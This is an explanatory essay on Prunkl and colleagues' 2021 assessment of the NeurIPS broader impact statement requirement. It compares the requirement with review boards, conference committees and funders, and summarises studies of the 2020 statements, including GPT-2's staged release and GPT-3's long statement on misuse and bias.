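# Prunkl et al.'s 2021 Assessment of the NeurIPS Broader Impact Requirement

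## The 2020 NeurIPS rule and the debate over publishing AI research

*Institutionalizing ethics in AI through broader impact requirements* assesses a rule that the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest conferences in artificial intelligence, set for its 2020 meeting. The rule required every submitted paper to include a broader impact statement, a section on the work's ethical aspects and its possible good and bad effects on society. Carina Prunkl, Carolyn Ashurst, Markus Anderljung, Helena Webb, Jan Leike and Allan Dafoe wrote the seven-page article. All six gave University of Oxford affiliations, five of them at the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale risks to humanity until it closed in 2024. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the article on February 17, 2021, as a Perspective, a format more for argument than for new data.

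Prunkl and colleagues thought the rule could help researchers notice risks sooner and policymakers hear about them in time to act. But they wrote that success was "by no means guaranteed" and would take substantial work on the rule's weaknesses. They left open whether the rule was worth having if stronger measures were available. They also treated it as a case of community-based governance, in which a research community makes and applies its own rules, as opposed to governance by law. They suggested that the lessons about this kind of governance might be the most important part of the article.

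Machine learning conferences can impose rules on researchers because careers in the field rest largely on papers at a handful of conferences, whereas in most sciences they rest on journal articles. NeurIPS is near the top of that list. It received over 9,400 full papers in 2020, according to *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021). Prunkl and colleagues give over 11,000, which may include abstracts registered a week before the paper deadline but never followed by a paper. NeurIPS accepted 1,899 papers, about one in five, according to Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2020 Venue Overview*. More than 20,000 people registered for the meeting, up from roughly 13,000 the year before, according to its general chair, Larochelle (2020).

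Brent Hecht, a computer scientist at Northwestern University whose proposal led to the rule, told Quartz in 2020 that publications directly affect careers, so changing what a paper must contain could change what people choose to work on. The linguist Emily Bender told the same outlet that there was "just about no buffer" between conferences and real life, since much of the work comes from company laboratories and much of the code is free for anyone to use.

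### GPT-2 and the question of what to publish

A year before the NeurIPS rule, AI researchers argued publicly about whether a laboratory should release everything it makes. On February 14, 2019, the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, or program trained to predict the next word of a text. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on 8 million web pages. Given an opening, it could continue in coherent prose for a page or more, though even on familiar topics only about half of its attempts were reasonable.

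OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the trained model, the dataset and the training code. It released only a technical paper and a much smaller model because it was worried that people could use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing.

OpenAI called the decision an experiment. Its staff were "not sure that it is the right decision today", and they knew that other researchers had the skill to build the same thing. They hoped it would allow time to discuss publication norms, the shared expectations about what AI research to publish, when, and with what precautions. People in biotechnology and cybersecurity had long debated similar questions.

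Commentators quickly disagreed over whether OpenAI should release the full GPT-2 model. In *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a contributor to the online magazine The Gradient defended the laboratory. In response to the objection that society had coped with fakes made in Photoshop, the contributor argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a writer at fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, made a case for release because that side had so far received little thoughtful input, but declined to say whether OpenAI had chosen wrongly.

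By May 2019, OpenAI had adopted what it called staged release, publishing increasingly large versions of GPT-2 with time between them to study the effects. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November. Outside partners ran tests between stages, with mixed results.

In August OpenAI reported that 72% of readers in one group had judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked the samples, so the figure applies to a propagandist working with the model, which is arguably the case that matters. OpenAI took the result as a reason for more caution. By November, readers had given the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the version already in circulation, and OpenAI counted the small difference in favor of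 release. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, though OpenAI had written in August that a usable detector would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy.

OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but this could have several explanations. The danger may never have been great, the delay may have worked, or nobody may have been in a position to see misuse of the smaller models. OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat. The nine months do show how much one laboratory's restraint depended on everyone else's. More than five groups told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters before the staged release was over. Some teams,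 including the software company Hugging Face, voluntarily held back their own large models too.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) lists staged release as a tactic that some researchers still recommend. It also gives a cautionary example from 2022, when Stability AI tried a version of staged release with its image generator Stable Diffusion and the model leaked 12 days after people first got access through a hosted service.

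Prunkl and colleagues do not discuss GPT-2, and their article is not a response to it, but the debate over its release is part of the article's context. OpenAI had to decide whether to release one model, and published the scientific paper regardless, while NeurIPS asked thousands of authors to write about the consequences of their work without withholding any of it. Still, some of the same people took part in both debates. OpenAI thanked Dafoe for comments on a draft of its February 2019 post. In December 2020, Ashurst helped open a NeurIPS workshop on the broader impacts of AI research. The program covered the new statements and included a panel on responsible publication, and Miles Brundage of OpenAI was among the speakers.

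### A proposal to change peer review

The rule descends directly from a proposal that predates GPT-2. A group of computer scientists from the Future of Computing Academy, part of the field's main professional society, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), posted it in March 2018 and later reissued it as a paper, *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021). They complained that nearly every computing paper advertises its benefits to society and almost none mentions the harms. They compared this to doctors who write up what a treatment cures and leave out the side effects, however serious.

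They proposed that peer reviewers require authors to "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative", with citations, in a section near the end of the paper. Papers usually covered the positive impacts already, so in practice reviewers would be insisting on the negative ones. An author presenting a new blockchain system would have to address its energy use, and an author presenting a new way to parcel out online piecework would have to address low pay. They offered a rough first test of which impacts were "reasonable" to consider. If a harm had received significant press coverage, authors doing related work should address it.

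They also said that if a paper will probably do more harm than good, its authors should first describe a technology or policy that could make the benefits outweigh the harms. If no such argument works and the document is a grant proposal, reviewers should be very critical, because taxpayers have no duty to fund research that harms them. A finished paper should still be published, but they wanted researchers who keep choosing antisocial projects to find it hard to get a job or tenure, much as plagiarists do. This career penalty is by far the most radical idea in the proposal, and NeurIPS did not adopt it.

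Hecht and colleagues most expected the objection that nobody can foresee how people will use a piece of research. They replied that authors already make such forecasts whenever they promise benefits, and that many harms are easy to foresee. For example, it was obvious years ahead that self-driving vehicles could put drivers out of work. The reply is convincing when authors claim benefits but say they can't predict harms. It is less convincing when a paper proves a theorem about optimization and makes no claims about society, and NeurIPS receives many such papers.

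They also expected boilerplate, with stock paragraphs copied from paper to paper, but were relaxed about it because they thought even boilerplate would be better than no statement at all. Prunkl and colleagues build on Hecht's list of benefits, but they are much less comfortable with boilerplate because they think poor statements can do harm.

### What the rule required

NeurIPS announced the requirement in February 2020 and, in its guidance, referred authors to Hecht and colleagues for motivation. The *Call For Papers* (2020) required authors to include "a statement of the potential broader impact of their work", covering "its ethical aspects and future societal consequences". Authors were to "discuss both positive and negative outcomes". The only purpose stated in the call was "to provide a balanced perspective".

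Papers could have up to eight pages of content, and the statement did not count toward that limit. It went on the extra pages, before the references, so authors did not have to cut scientific material to fit it. This also meant that the conference did not count the discussion of ethics as part of a paper's content.

In its FAQ for authors, NeurIPS (2020) allowed those whose work was "very theoretical", or so general that they foresaw no particular application, to write that a discussion of broader impact was not applicable. It supplied the sentence "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence." A statement that does no more than this is an opt-out. Authors decided for themselves whether they qualified. The two conditions are quite different, because a proof may have no foreseeable application, while a general method has too many to single one out. General methods can also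 cause concern, as GPT-2 did.

Under NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), reviewers had to answer two separate questions. The first was whether the authors had adequately addressed the broader impact of their work, which reviewers could answer with yes, no or only partially. The second was whether the submission itself raised ethical concerns. Answering yes gave the paper an ethics flag, which could send it to specialists, but reviewers were not to factor the flag into their score.

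NeurIPS told authors that it would not reject a submission solely because of its broader impact section. Under a separate clause of the call, however, it could reject the research itself on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific quality. The examples were work that creates or reinforces unfair bias and work with "a primary purpose of harm or injury". Neither example covers misuse of a general-purpose tool, which was the worry over GPT-2. An author with that sort of risk to report would have had to volunteer it in the statement, where a poor answer had little consequence.

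Authors had reason to be confused at first. In February Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, told VentureBeat that the statements would appear only in the final versions of papers, which reviewers never see. In its FAQ, NeurIPS later asked authors to include them in the version under review. Littman also said that norms for writing the statements were "not yet well established" and would probably take several conferences to form. NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist in 2021, after only one conference.

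VentureBeat reported mixed early reactions to the rule. Roger Grosse of the Vector Institute in Toronto complained that it would trivialize important issues, which he argued should be handled by researchers who specialize in ethics or social impact. Deborah Raji, then at the AI Now Institute in New York, called that attitude a misunderstanding of a researcher's responsibility. She thought the rule might be a response to recent papers such as one on a program that wrote comments for news stories and so could spread misinformation. She believed academic work reached the market so fast that researchers had to think from the start about how it would be used.

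### The ethics review

Alongside the statements, NeurIPS set up an ethics review, in which ethics specialists gave a second reading to papers that the ordinary reviewers had flagged. The program chairs, who run the reviewing and make the final decisions, appointed an ethics advisor and invited 22 reviewers with backgrounds in areas such as AI policy and fairness. *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, quotes the chairs' account of what happened.

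Thirteen papers went to the specialists. The conference rejected four of them on ethical grounds and conditionally accepted seven. Some of the seven needed a rewritten broader impact section with a clearer discussion of risks, and others needed changes such as the removal of a problematic dataset. The chairs did not give the outcome for the remaining two. Prunkl and colleagues report the same figures.

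Thirteen papers out of more than 9,400 is about one in 700. This is not the share of NeurIPS papers with ethical problems, because only flagged papers with strong technical reviews went on to ethics review. Flagged papers with weak science were rejected in the ordinary way, and the chairs' account does not give their number. The figure also depends on what reviewers happened to notice, and most of them had no training in ethics.

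Within this small group, the process had more force than the statements themselves. It could stop a paper that the technical reviewers liked, or oblige its authors to withdraw data. The chairs were pleased with the process and praised the specialists' assessments. The Computational Complexity blogger was more wary. He wrote that rejection might be fair if authors had broken professional rules or relied on biased data, but that there was "a fine line" between that and rejecting papers because someone dislikes their questions or results. He could not tell which had happened because he could not see what criteria the four papers had failed.

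## The comparison with review boards, program committees and research funders

NeurIPS had applied its rule only once when Prunkl and colleagues assessed it, and they cite no systematic study of the resulting statements. They instead looked at other institutions that already asked researchers to consider the consequences of their work, since experience with those older rules might show how the new one would fare. They chose three kinds of institution: institutional review boards (IRBs), which must approve research on human subjects before it begins; the program committees of some computer science conferences, which select the papers; and public research funders.

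Prunkl et al. compared review boards, program committees and research funders with the NeurIPS requirement on four features. One is whether the impacts considered are narrow or broad. Narrow impacts come from the research process itself, such as an injury to a volunteer in a drug trial. Broad impacts also include the effects of later uses of the research, such as job losses from a product built on it.

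| Form of oversight | Research covered | Impacts | Positive or negative | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS requirement | All, except very theoretical work | Broad | Both | Late |
| IRBs | Human subjects | Narrow | Both | Early |
| ACM conferences | Varies | Narrow | Both | Late |
| Funding bodies | All | Broad | Mainly positive | Early |

None of the precedents matches NeurIPS on both scope and timing. Funders ask about broad impacts before the work starts, while the ACM conferences consider narrow impacts at a late stage. Prunkl and colleagues therefore had no record of what happens when researchers must discuss broad impacts after finishing the work, and had to base their prediction on partial matches.

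### Review boards

In the US, a federal regulation called the Common Rule governs institutional review boards (IRBs). According to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a board needs at least five members, including a nonscientist and someone from outside the institution. The board can approve a study, require changes or refuse it, and can later suspend approval if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm.

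The regulation also instructs boards not to consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A board reviewing a study of facial recognition would therefore weigh the privacy of the people photographed, but not how police might use the finished system.

Prunkl and colleagues report that opinions on IRBs are mixed. Critics complain that the boards are bureaucratic and inefficient and, above all, that they reach different decisions on similar research. The article cites five studies from 1982 to 2005 on this variation, all of them about medical or health research. In surveys, researchers still tend to call the boards useful and necessary.

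Results from other studies are less uniform. In *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, researchers sent one clinical study to 19 boards and another to 16. Eleven of the 19 asked for no changes to the first study, and seven wanted changes to the consent documents. Half of the 16 wanted such changes to the second. Only two boards in each group asked to change the research plan, and many of the requests about consent forms concerned grammar and readability. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* describes a hospital study that all 14 sites approved without revisions. That study was about improving care, and the boards may have had little to argue about.

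Even when boards agree, they may not have reviewed carefully. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study in which Lidz and colleagues documented 104 reviews by 20 panels at large medical institutions. The panels requested changes to the consent document in 88% of cases, but half of the reviews did not compare risks with benefits, which is supposed to be a central part of the panels' job.

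Review boards do vary, but much of the variation concerns paperwork rather than whether a study should go ahead. The Common Rule now generally requires a single board to decide for all the US institutions taking part in a study. This spares researchers conflicting decisions on the same study, but it doesn't make different boards' judgments more consistent.

### The Encore case

Several ACM conferences on networks and internet measurement, including SIGCOMM, require authors to deal with their IRBs first and reserve the right to then judge a paper's ethics themselves. They rarely reject papers on ethical grounds. Prunkl and colleagues focus on one paper that SIGCOMM accepted in 2015.

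*Encore* (Burnett and Feamster, 2015) presented a way to measure internet censorship without recruiting volunteers in censored countries. A website owner adds one line of code to a page. When someone visits, the code makes their browser try to load an item from a site that a government may be blocking, then reports whether it loaded. Visitors don't see this happen and haven't agreed to it. The researchers collected measurements from 88,260 IP addresses in 170 countries, including China and Iran.

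According to Narayanan and Zevenbergen's *No Encore for Encore?*, the program committee had three main objections. First, advertising trackers also make browsers contact other sites, but those requests at least notionally reflect what the user intended, unlike Encore's. Second, people whose browsers requested banned pages might be punished in countries without due process. Third, most people living under censorship would probably refuse to take part if asked.

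Burnett and Feamster replied that asking users for consent was impractical, since they would have had to explain how web trackers work to strangers in many languages. They also argued that consent does not reduce the danger to users and might increase it, because someone who has agreed to take part can no longer plausibly deny knowing. Their published results covered only Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, which ordinary web pages contact all the time.

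After heated debate, the committee accepted the paper but put its own statement at the top. The committee endorsed neither the technique nor the experiments, and blamed the controversy largely on the lack of accepted guidelines for measuring censorship. It said it would have rejected the paper without review if the authors had not engaged with their IRBs, or if the boards had found the work unethical. The authors had done so, and the boards "did not flag the research as unethical".

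This is true, but the boards at Georgia Tech and Princeton had declined to review Encore because they did not consider it human subjects research, as it collected no personally identifiable information. The committee's precondition was presumably meant to ensure that somebody had examined the ethics before the paper arrived. The authors met that precondition although neither board had formally done so.

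Prunkl and colleagues conclude from the Encore case that oversight by a research community can suffer when its members have not yet agreed on norms. This reading is their own, since the workshop report they cite for it dates from 2014, before SIGCOMM received the paper. The reading is fair, but the committee's statement can also be seen as a step toward a norm, since the committee proposed as a core principle for future guidelines that experiments should not expose users to an appreciable risk of substantial harm without informed consent.

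They offer a counterexample in which a community pressed its view successfully. After PNAS published an experiment on how emotions spread through social networks, pressure from researchers led the journal to attach an editorial expression of concern. In both cases, though, the journal or conference added its note after the research was finished.

### Research funders

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) judges grant applications on two criteria, intellectual merit and broader impacts. Some scientists welcome the second because it makes them reflect on what their work is for. Others consider it inappropriate, confusing or burdensome, and point out that many of the resulting statements are poor. Prunkl and colleagues cite two sources for these reactions, both from 2007, and also note a dispute over whether scientific peers are the right people to assess effects on society.

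British grant applications used to have a separate section on impact. The research councils introduced "Pathways to Impact" in 2009, according to the University of Manchester's *Changes to UKRI Pathways to Impact*. Applicants wrote two pages on how they would reach people outside academia, plus a summary of who would benefit. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funder, dropped both from March 1, 2020, as its social science council, the ESRC, had announced that January. NeurIPS introduced its separate impact section within weeks of that change.

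Prunkl and colleagues explain that UKRI scrapped its Pathways to Impact requirement because it wanted applicants to build impact into the project rather than treat it as an add-on. The University of Bath's *Changes to Pathways to Impact* gives the same reason and adds that UKRI wanted to cut bureaucracy. The decision was controversial, and two years later UKRI was consulting on the role of impact in applications, according to Research Professional News' *Consultation follows controversial move to scrap Pathways to Impact requirement from applications*.

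UKRI's current form, last updated in September 2026, no longer fits the "mainly positive" label. In *Applicant-led opportunities in the Funding Service*, UKRI tells applicants to show how they will minimize unintended negative impacts and asks how someone could misuse the research. Applicants now address benefits to society in the main questions about the project's aims and methods, but most of the material on harm is in a separate section on ethics and responsible research. UKRI's experience is therefore a weaker argument against separate statements than it looked in 2021, at least for harms.

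The funding study closest to the NeurIPS rule examined a pilot by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the largest public funder of basic innovation research in the UK. Applicants for funding for nanoscience that could help capture and use carbon dioxide had to submit a risk register, which listed the possible effects of their work on health, the environment and society and assessed the risks. Owen and Goldberg (2010), in *Responsible Innovation*, found that most applicants listed only risks they could identify and manage with some certainty, such as researchers' exposure to nanoparticles in the laboratory. Few mentioned wider environmental impacts, and none identified future impacts on society.

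In interviews, applicants said they felt "out of their depth" because they had no guidance on how to assess impacts. But some brought in investigators from outside engineering and nanoscience and planned to study wider effects during the project, in some cases with public engagement.

EPSRC had made this easier than NeurIPS did. According to a summary of a workshop held by EPSRC (2010), money was available for good social science within the projects, other researchers reviewed the registers, and the funding panel treated them as a secondary criterion. Participants broadly supported the approach but agreed that it should apply to a whole research program rather than a single project. A NeurIPS paper is usually smaller than either. EPSRC published a policy on responsible innovation in 2013, according to *The EPSRC's Policy of Responsible Innovation from a Trading Zones Perspective*.

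### What carries over to NeurIPS

Prunkl and colleagues draw four lessons from these precedents:

1. Assessors can disagree widely even about well-defined impacts, so reviews need to be consistent, transparent and done by people with relevant expertise.
2. If peers judge the statements before the community has settled its norms, their disagreements may undermine the oversight.
3. Without training and guidance, researchers may feel overwhelmed by broader impacts or fail to consider them.
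4. Specialists from other disciplines can improve the assessment.

The argument from IRBs relies on the unstated premise that broad impacts are harder to judge than narrow ones. Broad impacts depend on what other people will later do with the research, whereas boards judging narrow impacts have a regulation to follow and identifiable people to protect. Since boards still disagree about narrow impacts, people assessing broad impacts should disagree at least as much.

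A later experiment in biology supports the conclusion. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, asked 18 experienced reviewers to rate four student projects for the risk that someone could misuse them to do harm. Between eight and eleven reviewers rated each project. On some projects their ratings covered four of the five points on the scale, and the reviewers also disagreed about what the students should do to reduce the risk. Their estimates of how much of current synthetic biology could be misused in this way ranged from 3% to 100%.

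These reviewers worked alone, whereas an IRB discusses a study before deciding. The researchers had also deliberately picked projects that raised some concern, and no one rated narrow impacts for comparison. The experiment therefore shows that experts can disagree a great deal about broad impacts, but not that they disagree more than IRBs do.

How much disagreement between reviewers matters depends on the consequences of their judgment. Two NeurIPS reviewers could disagree about a broader impact statement with little effect on its author, because the conference would not reject a paper solely over the statement. The ethics review could stop a paper, so the record of IRBs is a better guide to that review, which handled 13 papers, than to the impact statements, which thousands of authors wrote.

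Lessons about incentives are harder to apply to NeurIPS. Researchers who need IRB approval cannot start until they get it. Grant applicants compete for money, so they have reason to write well about impact but also to leave out anything alarming. NeurIPS authors faced neither pressure from the statement itself. That might have made them more candid than grant applicants, or it might have led them to write two lines and move on, and the precedents don't show which.

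The lesson about guidance depends on why the nanoscience applicants left out societal impacts. If they didn't know how to assess such impacts, computer scientists would probably have the same trouble, but if they were protecting their chances of a grant, the result is much less relevant to NeurIPS. The interviews favor the first explanation, although people more readily admit to lacking expertise than to withholding something. The evidence for involving specialists is weaker. Applicants who brought in other disciplines may have already cared more about wider impacts, and Owen and Goldberg link the better proposals to a strong commitment to responsible research.

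### Why late timing matters

By the time authors submit a paper to NeurIPS, they have chosen the problem, gathered the data and run the experiments. If the research process did harm, the impact statement cannot undo it. Narayanan and Zevenbergen make the same criticism of program committees, which also review research only after it is complete.

Encore shows how much can happen before a committee sees a paper. The system began collecting data from real users in March 2014, with a list of more than 300 web addresses. Burnett and Feamster discussed the ethics with a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute that month, and in May they cut the list to a few sites out of ethical concern. They submitted the paper to SIGCOMM almost nine months later. The committee could object to the experiment, but the researchers had already made the change that did most to protect users, and some users had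 been exposed to the longer list before they made it.

Late review does less damage when the concern is broad impacts, because most misuse of a method happens after publication. A conference can still ask authors to withdraw a dataset or explain a danger. But authors who realize at this stage that another design would have been safer would have to throw away months of work to change it, which gives them a strong motive to decide that the design was fine.

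Acting early also has a drawback. *Just a Cog in the Machine?* describes a dilemma identified by David Collingridge. A technology's impacts are hard to predict at the start, but by the time they are clear, the technology may be too entrenched to change. Unlike the nanoscience applicants, researchers who have finished a paper at least know what they have made.

Early review can still change a project. In REF's *Governing science and technology responsibly*, a case study for the UK's national research assessment, researchers describe applying a framework for responsible innovation to a geoengineering project called SPICE, and credit the framework with the withdrawal of a planned field trial. The trial would have been the UK's first of a technology meant to reflect sunlight away from the Earth. The researchers had an interest in claiming credit, but regardless of what led to the withdrawal,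 it was possible because the trial had not yet taken place.

A conference rule might gain some of this early influence if it stayed in place, because researchers would know when choosing a project that they would later have to account for its impacts. Hecht hoped, among other things, that changing peer review would have this effect. The requirement could hardly have had it on the 2020 papers, since many of the projects must already have been under way when NeurIPS announced it.

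## Predicted benefits and harms, and what the 2020 statements showed

Prunkl and colleagues identified four potential benefits and six potential harms of a broader impact requirement, and traced the harms to seven causes. The first statements were already public when their article appeared in February 2021, but nobody had analyzed the full set. Two later studies of the statements tested some of these predictions, and a small late-2020 survey of authors covers some of the others.

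### Four possible benefits

The benefits are anticipation, action, reflection and awareness, and coordination. They closely match the steps that EPSRC, the funder behind the nanoscience pilot, recommends for responsible innovation.

Anticipation means noticing an effect of research sooner, or one that everyone would otherwise miss. Researchers are well placed to do this because they know how their method works and where it fails. Early notice would also ease the "pacing problem", the long delay between a disruptive technology and the rules for it. For example, a regulator who learns about voice cloning from the paper that introduces it has more time to write rules than one who learns about it after it has been used for fraud.

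One predicted benefit is that people can act on warnings of harm. Researchers can look for a fix or change direction, policymakers can prevent a harm rather than deal with it afterward, and the public can press companies for better products.

Reflection and awareness concern the habits of authors and readers. Prunkl and colleagues hoped the rule would eventually produce a generation of researchers who had thought carefully about the effects of their work and chosen their projects accordingly.

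Reading many statements together could help coordination by showing where AI researchers agree about a risk, which helps policymakers, and where they disagree and need to talk. Writing a statement might also lead researchers to consult people in other fields, as some of the nanoscience applicants did.

Some of these benefits are easier to observe than others. An author can reflect while writing the statement, even if nobody reads it, but action requires someone to do something differently because of it, perhaps years later.

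### Six possible harms

The most obvious harm is poor-quality statements, which might be uninformative, biased, misleading or too speculative. Several NeurIPS referees had already complained on social media about the statements they saw.

A less obvious harm is that the requirement could trivialize ethics. A few sentences at the end of a paper may suggest that anyone can work out what a technique will do to society. Prunkl and colleagues compared asking computer scientists to write about ethics with asking an ethicist to add a statement on whether computers can feasibly implement a concept such as fairness, which would seem inappropriate. They also worried that shallow assessments would become more common than careful ones.

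Authors might develop negative attitudes too. If they find the task burdensome, confusing or punitive, they could turn against responsible research in general.

A statement that leaves out or understates a risk can give readers a false sense of security. Suppose the developers of a face recognition system write carefully about privacy but never mention that the system misidentifies some groups more often than others. Readers may assume that the statement covers the main dangers, and end up worse informed than if there had been no statement.

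The rule could also unintentionally lead people to think that individual researchers are the best judges of their own work, when reducing harm takes many people with different expertise. It could make ethics seem like an afterthought, which UKRI wanted to avoid when it dropped its separate impact section.

Finally, the rule could polarize researchers along political or institutional lines, or between those with resources for this kind of work and those without. Papers might also become more political.

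Prunkl and colleagues thought these harms could be worse when authors must discuss negative impacts and when the discussion is separate from the rest of the paper. Both were true of NeurIPS in 2020.

### Seven causes

Two of the causes are about the task itself. Predicting how research will be used is hard, even for social scientists who specialize in such forecasts. The same improvement in image recognition, for example, might end up in a cancer scanner or a surveillance drone. Researchers also lacked guidance, since nobody had yet established what a good statement looked like.

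Two more problems concern how NeurIPS ran the process. Its purpose was unclear because the organizers had not said precisely whether they wanted to raise awareness, catch unethical research, make researchers take responsibility, or some combination of these. This also makes it hard to judge whether the rule worked. The procedure was also opaque, so authors could not easily tell how reviewers would assess a statement or how it related to the ethics review. If decisions then seem political or prejudiced, researchers will resist.

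The other three causes affect authors directly. Writing a good statement takes time, and close to a deadline another experiment improves a paper's chance of acceptance more than another paragraph on societal impact. Institutional pressure encourages authors to stress benefits. A researcher at a company that sells the technology has reason to write about a minor risk and leave out one that could lead to a lawsuit.

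Bias can have the same result without any outside pressure. In motivated reasoning, people interpret evidence to favor the conclusion they want, so someone who has spent a year on a method may sincerely decide that its dangers are remote. The resulting statement could look just like one written to protect an employer, so readers cannot tell from the statement alone which cause was at work.

### The 1,898 statements

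The largest test is *AI Ethics Statements*, by Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021). They extracted the statement from every paper in the NeurIPS 2020 proceedings except one that had been taken down, and combined the texts with data on the authors' institutions, locations and subject areas. Carolyn Ashurst also co-wrote the assessment, and the team sorted its evidence under the assessment's headings. This makes the two easy to compare, but effects the assessment hadn't listed were less likely to get attention. The team published its data and code, so others can sort the statements differently.

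The average statement was 169 words, or about seven sentences. The median was lower, at 138 words, because a few very long statements raised the average. NeurIPS gave authors a 191-word example, so many of them may have written what they thought the conference expected.

About 10% of authors opted out. Ashurst and colleagues assumed that anyone who wrote more than 60 words had made an attempt, and they labeled the 361 shorter statements by hand. They found 74 of these ambiguous, such as statements that implied the question did not apply but went on to mention real applications. They counted 45 of the 74 as opt-outs. The rate would have been 11% if they had counted all 74 and 7% if they had counted none, so the ambiguous cases don't affect the estimate much. The 60-word rule may affect it more, since an explanation that there is nothing to discuss can easily run to 70 words.

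| Primary subject area | Papers | Opt-outs | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |

Opt-outs varied far more by subject than by region or type of employer. Theory and optimization made up about a sixth of the papers but more than two-fifths of the opt-outs. This is roughly consistent with the exemption for theoretical work, though three-quarters of the theorists still wrote a statement.

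Ashurst and colleagues take the high response rate as evidence of reflection, but this evidence is fairly weak. The section was mandatory and reviewers checked it, so an author could have written a paragraph to be safe. The study also covers only accepted papers, and the ethics review had already made some authors rewrite their statements, so the statements in rejected papers may have been worse.

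### Two words and 4,337 words

The shortest statements in the collection read "Not applicable." One is in a single-author paper on a fast algorithm for a step in several statistical estimation problems. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, is in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2.

The GPT-3 team focused on harms to encourage work on reducing them. They monitored forums where people discuss disinformation, malware and fraud, and consulted professional threat analysts about state-sponsored groups. They had found much discussion of misuse after GPT-2's release, but fewer experiments since and no successful deployments. They judged that less skilled groups posed no immediate threat, but expected that researchers would eventually build models reliable and steerable enough to attract more interest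 from malicious actors.

They also tested the model for bias. When they gave it openings such as "The detective was a", it was more likely to continue with a male word than a female one for 83% of 388 occupations. In other tests, words such as "terrorism" appeared more often with Islam than with other religions. A shorter part of the statement covered energy use. According to the list of contributions, one person did the threat analysis, another did the fairness analysis, and a third led the work on ethical impacts.

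In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), one reviewer wrote that the broader impact section could make "a great NeurIPS paper in itself", and another wanted more of it in the main text, with some experimental results moved to the appendix. According to the meta-review, which summarizes the case for acceptance, the team had dealt thoroughly with the risk of attracting malicious actors. The paper won one of the conference's best paper awards.

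The gap between the two statements is weak evidence of how conscientious the authors were. "Not applicable" is a defensible answer for an estimation algorithm. OpenAI's paper had 31 authors, including people whose main contribution was the ethical analysis. Prunkl and colleagues feared that this difference in resources could divide researchers, although the contrast does not show that it did.

The requirement may also have contributed little to the longer statement. OpenAI had spent much of 2019, before the requirement existed, studying the misuse of GPT-2, and one reviewer read the statement as a response to criticism of that earlier work. The requirement let OpenAI include the analysis in the paper without counting it toward the page limit, but OpenAI might well have done most of the analysis anyway.

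The GPT-3 paper's statement is long enough to distort an average. Statements in the 35 natural language processing papers had a mean length of 340 words, which falls to 223 without GPT-3. That is still more than the mean of 166 words for computer vision, a field that includes face recognition.

### What the authors wrote about

For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos read a random sample of 300 statements and coded them by theme. Efficiency came up in 30%, bias in 24%, robustness and reliability in 21%, and privacy in 19%. The environment and interpretability (whether people can understand how a system reaches its outputs) each came up in 10%, and labor in 6%. Given the sample size, the larger figures have a margin of error of about five percentage points. The first author did most of the coding, so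 the shares depend heavily on one person's judgment.

Ashurst and colleagues counted words in the full set and found similar themes. "Privacy" occurred 403 times and "safety" 202 times. They also counted words such as "robust", "adversarial" and "bias", which machine learning researchers routinely use in a technical sense, so the close reading of 300 statements is better evidence of what worried authors.

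These results give some support to the prediction about coordination, since they show which risks many authors recognized and which few did. But authors who mentioned the same risk may not have agreed on how serious it was. The common themes may also partly reflect press coverage, since Hecht and colleagues had pointed authors to harms reported there. The authors also came from a narrow range of places. Two-thirds of the papers had at least one author at a North American institution, and only three had one in Africa.

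The evidence that the statements helped people anticipate harms is weaker. Bias and privacy were already familiar concerns in 2020, so a policymaker would have learned little from reading about them again. Some authors may have spotted a danger before anyone else did, but finding out would require comparing individual statements with later events, which neither study did.

The evidence of poor-quality statements is stronger. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that some authors mentioned only benefits, denied any negative consequences, or mentioned them only briefly. Some discussed only the effects on their own technical field. Authors who recommended ways to reduce harm were often vague about who should carry them out.

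Ashurst and colleagues looked for the same imbalance by counting words related to "positive" and "negative", which appeared an average of 4.6 and 3.6 times per statement, respectively. They call this a crude proxy. For example, it misses a sentence saying that a method could help hospitals, which implies a benefit without using a positive word. Still, 80% of the statements contained at least one negative term. Hecht and colleagues had complained that computing papers almost never mentioned harms, so even lopsided statements may have been an improvement.

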